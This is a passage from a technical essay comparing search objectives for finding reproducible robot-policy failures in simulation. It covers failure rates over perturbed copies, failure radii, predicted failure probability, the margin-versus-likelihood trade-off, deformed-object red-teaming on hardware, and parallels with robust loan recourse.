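They then 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimized so that the classifier would label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos and a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball, optimized in the same way, an espresso in 59 photos and classified it correctly in 10. The transformations included colour errors from printing, so the objective covered part of the difference between simulation and reality as well as changes of viewpoint. An engineer testing a robot could similarly vary the simulator's friction and contact stiffness from copy to copy.

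Athalye and colleagues found that making the attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image. The attack also involves a single classification of a still image, so its success is weak evidence about failures that build up over hundreds of actions.

### The cost of m simulations per candidate

If a run takes two seconds, a search that tries 1,000 candidates takes 33 minutes with one run per candidate and about 36 hours with 64 copies of each, unless the simulator can run the copies in parallel. The program needs much less computing time if it uses the copies only to check failures it has already found. Ten thousand random plug insertions give about 27 failures, so 20 copies of each failure add only 540 runs.

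If the program requires every copy to fail, it can stop at the first success, so it rejects most weak candidates early. A failure exactly on a flat boundary takes two copies on average to produce a success. With 20 copies, a failure that repeats half the time passes this test about once in a million attempts, and one that repeats 84% of the time passes in 3% of attempts.

Estimating the repeat probability accurately takes more runs. In *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), who work on automated loan decisions, use a bound that also applies here. With m copies, the chance that the observed share exceeds the true repeat probability by more than δ is at most exp(−2mδ²). So 150 copies are enough to be 95% confident that the true probability is no more than 10 percentage points below the observed share, and reducing that margin to 5 points takes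 600.

The engineer can't be as confident in the rate measured for the winner of a search. Suppose 100 candidates each have a 50% chance of repeating, and the program tests each with 64 copies. The best of them will appear to repeat about 66% of the time by luck. The engineer therefore has to test the winning scenario with new copies before she reports its rate.

### Maximizing the radius within which every test fails

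The third objective is to

maximize r(x) = the largest r for which every tested scenario within r of x fails.

The program tests scenarios around each candidate, records the distance to the nearest success and moves to where that distance is larger. If the plug fails only between 3.0 and 3.5 mm, the search settles at 3.25 mm, the middle of that range. If the plug fails everywhere beyond 3 mm, the search goes to 10 mm, the maximum allowed.

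A radius is harder to establish than a rate. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* that if nothing is known about a model's smoothness, the result at one point is no evidence of the result at the next. There could be small holes between the tested points where the result is different. A physical task is usually smoother, but an engineer still can't be sure she hasn't missed a hole. Holes don't invalidate the failure rate from the second objective, because randomly drawn copies will fall into them about as often as real replays do.

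The radius also predicts the repeat probability poorly when there are many conditions, as the section on boundary distance explained.

A computer can sometimes prove that a neural network fails on a whole region of inputs. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) run an ordinary attack many times, draw a box around the resulting images and pass it to a verifier, a program that bounds the network's output over the whole box. If the verifier cannot prove that the network mislabels every image inside, they trim the sides of the box that matter most and try again. They do not maximize the box's size directly because each optimization step would require a complete verification, and a poor starting box leads to a small final one.

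On one image classifier, this took about two minutes and produced a region containing about 10⁵⁷³ mislabelled images. The count is this large because each image has 3,072 colour values, even though the region allows an average of only about 1.5 settings per value.

The method needs the network's equations. To apply it to a robot, an engineer would also have to put the physics engine and hundreds of successive decisions through the verifier. If she can run the simulator but has no access to its equations, she has to rely on sampling.

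### Choosing the highest predicted failure probability

The fourth objective uses a trained predictor f(x), which estimates the chance that the policy fails in scenario x:

choose the x with the highest f(x).

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that, with a perfect failure predictor, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the scenario with the highest failure probability repeatedly until the policy failed. Real predictors make mistakes, so their program draws n scenarios from the natural distribution, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new scenarios until it finds a failure.

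A reliable policy produces too few failures to train a failure predictor. In one study, a simulated humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training, so the researchers trained the predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which fell more often. Using the predictor, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5. This method works only if the earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one.

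The predictor averages over randomness in the policy and its surroundings, but not over errors in setting up the scenario. If the starting conditions fully determine the outcome, every failure, including those at the boundary, has a true failure probability of 1. Any margin then comes from how the predictor generalizes.

If the predictor correctly ranks larger plug misalignments as riskier, increasing the number of scenarios drawn, n, leads the search to choose a larger misalignment. With n = 100, the chosen misalignment is typically about 2.7 mm, and the plug usually goes in. With n = 1,000 it is about 3.4 mm, where failures repeat 79% of the time, and with n = 10,000 it is about 4 mm. The extra draws take little computation, since the program evaluates the predictor n times but simulates only one scenario.

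| Objective | Result for the plug | Simulations per candidate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Any misalignment from 3 to 10 mm | 1 | Can prefer failures at the boundary |
| Failure rate over copies | Up to 10 mm, with almost no difference beyond 4.5 mm | m | Cost; simulator bias |
| Radius of failing tests | 10 mm | Many, increasing with the number of conditions | Can miss holes between tests |
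| Predicted failure probability | About 3.4 mm with n = 1,000 | At most 1 | Depends on the predictor |

### The price of a margin

The second and third objectives both lead the search to a misalignment of 10 mm, which will practically never occur in use. To avoid this, the engineer has to include likelihood in the search. For a replay error of 0.5 mm, the table shows how the repeat probability and the likelihood change as the plug moves past the boundary.

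| Misalignment | Repeat probability | Probability density, relative to 3.0 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mm | 50% | 100% |
| 3.25 mm | 69% | 46% |
| 3.5 mm | 84% | 20% |
| 4.0 mm | 98% | 3% |
| 4.5 mm | 99.9% | 0.4% |

The first half millimetre of margin raises the repeat probability by 34 percentage points and divides the density by five. The next half millimetre adds only 14 points and divides the remaining density by nearly seven.

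Multiplying the two columns to get a single score does not work, because the product is highest at about 2.6 mm, where the plug goes in and fewer than a quarter of replays fail. Likelihood rises so quickly towards normal conditions that it outweighs the lower chance of failure.

It works better to fix the repeat probability and then look for the most likely scenario that reaches it. For a flat boundary, the failure must lie

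b + τΦ⁻¹(q)

past the simulated boundary, where q is the required repeat probability, τ is the replay error, b is the simulator bias, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the simulator is accurate and the engineer wants 90%, the answer is 0.64 mm. The search should then return a misalignment of 3.64 mm, with 12% of the density at the boundary.

A laboratory that can replay failures more precisely needs a smaller margin. With a replay error of 0.25 mm, a 90% repeat probability requires only 3.32 mm, where the density is 36% of its value at the boundary. Simulator bias increases the margin needed. If the real boundary might be half a millimetre further out, the search has to go to 4.14 mm to be safe, where the density is 2% of its value at the boundary.

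A low-density scenario also represents few of the failures that will occur in use. Only 17% of the plug's failures have a misalignment above 3.5 mm, and 2% above 4 mm. The conflict between margin and likelihood largely disappears when failures fill a broad region of common conditions. For example, a policy that cannot reach a bottle in its new position fails whether the bottle is 25 or 30 cm from the old one, and the two positions may be equally likely.

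### Object shapes that make robots fail

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the second objective to robots and tested the results on hardware. Their program deforms an object until a policy can no longer handle it. They call the resulting objects CrashShapes.

The program deforms an object by moving a few points on its surface, holding others in place and bending the rest smoothly to fit. An AI model that interprets images usually suggests which points to move. The program then tries ten shapes in each of ten rounds. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and randomly changes half the point movements for the next round.

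Each shape's score is the policy's average result over many randomized trials. For grasping, the simulator ran 64 trials per shape, moving the object by up to 2 cm in each direction and turning it by up to 45°. The robot had to lift the object and hold it during a sideways shake. For plug insertion, the simulator ran 128 trials per shape, moving the socket by up to 10 cm in each horizontal direction. A complete search took 6,400 grasps or 12,800 insertions per object, and between half an hour and four hours on one graphics processor.

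Goel and colleagues 3D-printed four of the shapes and again varied the pose from trial to trial:

| Task | Original object | Deformed object | Trials per shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug, first shape | 90% succeeded | 22.5% | 40 |
| Inserting a USB plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 40 |
| Grasping a mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | 20 |
| Grasping a screwdriver | 90% | 35% | 20 |

In each comparison, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The two plugs had succeeded in 25% and 45% of simulated trials, so the simulator also predicted their real success rates fairly well.

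These are failure rates for a shape across many poses, not the probability that one exact scenario will fail again. A printer can reproduce a shape precisely, and if that shape fails in most poses, a positioning error is unlikely to prevent the failure. The insertion policy also received the target's position to within 1 mm, so it could correct for most of the socket's movement. The trials therefore show that the weakness persists across changes of position that the policy can detect, but they give less information about small errors that it can't.

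In simulation, limiting how far the surface points could move made the relative drops in success smaller. The drop shrank from 76% to 58% for grasping, from 99% to 45% for opening drawers, and from 74% to 61% and 72% to 43% for the two insertion policies. This fits the trade-off for the plug, where shapes closer to the original cause failures less reliably. Some of these drops are probably overstated, because each is the largest found among all the shapes tried, and part of a shape's low score can be due to chance.

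The study cannot show whether the failures carried over to hardware because the search averaged over poses, since no version of the search scored shapes in a single pose. The comparisons varied only how the program chose the surface points and whether an optimizer guided the search. Even random deformations reduced grasping success by 63% to 65%, compared with 68% to 76% with the optimizer. Shapes that cause failures therefore seem to have been easy to find, and a single-pose search might also have found some that fail on the real robot. An engineer could test this by printing shapes from single-pose and pose-averaged searches and comparing them on the robot over the same set of poses.

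Further training on the deformed shapes also improved the policy. After training on the first deformed plug in simulation, the policy inserted it in 90% of real trials, up from 22.5%. Training on the second shape raised success from 55% to 82.5%. However, the policy trained on the first shape did worse on the original plug, inserting it in 87.5% of simulated trials, down from 96%.

### A parallel in loan decisions

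Researchers have studied the same trade-off in more detail in automated decisions. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation gives the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. Guyomard and colleagues give the example of an applicant advised to raise their salary by $200, which would put them right at the software's decision boundary. The applicant gets a raise of $199 and is rejected again.

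Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, calculate how often such advice fails when people follow it imprecisely. When the errors are normally distributed and the boundary is flat, their formula matches the one for the probability that a robot failure repeats. Advice that takes someone exactly to the boundary fails half the time, and making it more reliable requires asking them for a larger change.

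They tested this on three datasets, with two kinds of model for each. Advice from a standard method that looks for small changes failed in 43% to 50% of simulated attempts. Advice from their own method, which allowed a failure rate of at most 35%, failed in 24% to 35%, but the changes it recommended were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large.

Methods that required the advice to survive every small error, much like the radius objective, had even greater drawbacks. For a neural network trained on census data, one such method reduced failures to zero, but its changes were nearly 14 times as large as those from Pawelczyk and colleagues' method. Another found working advice for only 2% to 6% of applicants when the model was a neural network.

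Guyomard and colleagues warn that the formula assumes a flat boundary, so advice can fail more often than the formula predicts when the boundary is curved. They instead estimate the risk from randomly perturbed copies. For a robot, this is a reason to simulate perturbed copies of a scenario even when the engineer has a good estimate of its distance from the boundary.

Virgolin and Fracaros add that errors also affect the features an applicant was told to leave alone. Robustness to these errors was harder to achieve and took more computation. A robot search can miss errors of this kind if it perturbs only the misalignment it changed and keeps friction and tilt at their normal values. The comparison has limits, since a loan decision involves no physics and the software gives the same answer every time, but the trade-off depends only on the geometry of the boundary.

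### Are deep failures realistic?

A search that rewards failing by a wide margin can end up outside the conditions the robot was built for. Jodat and colleagues tested an aircraft autopilot that has to reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. It failed whenever the pilot pointed the nose down and left the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. These failures are easy to reproduce and lie far from any success, but no autopilot could avoid them. According to the aircraft's handbook, climbing requires more throttle and a nose that is not pointing down.

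To identify such cases, Jodat and colleagues train a program to summarize the failures as short rules. An expert can then compare these rules with what the system is meant to handle. The rules were more accurate when the tests covered the whole range of conditions than when they were concentrated near the boundary.

Simulators can also produce impossible situations. *DeepQTest* (2023) examines the unrealistic scenarios that an earlier program generated when searching for car crashes. These scenarios involved sudden changes in the time of day or weather, obstacles that appeared too close to the car, and overlapping objects.

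The share of unavoidable failures varies widely between searches. In *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024), 141 of 3,730 simulated runs contained collisions the car could not have avoided. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) estimates that an ideal driving system could have prevented more than 90% of the generated accidents by acting about two seconds earlier.

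The figures are less favourable in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before impact, the car had 5 m of free space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. In one setup, 40% of its collisions were avoidable. In another, 80% were, compared with 31% of a rival program's collisions. None of these studies measured how far failures were from the boundary, so they don't show whether deep failures are unrealistic more often than shallow ones.

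An engineer can avoid most of this problem by restricting the search to conditions the robot is supposed to handle and checking that another controller, or a person, can complete the task in them. The restriction also helps answer the objection that deep failures are already known. Engineers already know that a plug held 10 mm off will miss its socket. But if the specified tolerance is 5 mm, they would learn something new from a failure at 4 mm, and that failure will repeat in almost every replay.

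### Reporting both kinds of failure

Failures near the boundary are useful even when they repeat only half the time, because they show how much error the policy tolerates and can be easier to learn from. A policy that learns by trial and error from success or failure alone gets no guidance from a scenario in which it always fails, so Zhao and colleagues' search avoids such scenarios. The policy could learn from the deformed plugs because it already inserted them in 25% and 45% of simulated trials before the extra training.

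Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, show how to report several properties of a failure separately. They study world models, which predict what will happen after a robot's actions, and search for starting conditions that lead to large prediction errors. After the search, they fix the list of results and retest them with new random seeds and under slightly different conditions. In one task, the error score averaged 1.25 in conditions near the worst cases, 0.61 near middling cases and 0.55 near random ones. The large errors therefore extended beyond the exact conditions the search had found, although the search had not rewarded this. These are prediction errors, so the numbers do not apply to failures of a robot's policy.

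For the plug, an engineer could report the failure at 3.0 mm as the limit of the policy's tolerance and the one at 3.64 mm as the case to replay. She could list the severity, likelihood and failure rate over perturbed copies for each. Replaying failures both at the boundary and beyond it also helps her check the simulator. Suppose she suspects that the real boundary is at 4 mm, not at 3 mm as in the simulator. If she replays a failure found at 4 mm and the robot succeeds, the odds shift about 22 to 1 towards her suspicion, whereas a success at 3 mm shifts them only 2 to 1. If the robot fails again, the replay at 3 mm is more informative and shifts the odds 22 to 1 in favour of the simulator.
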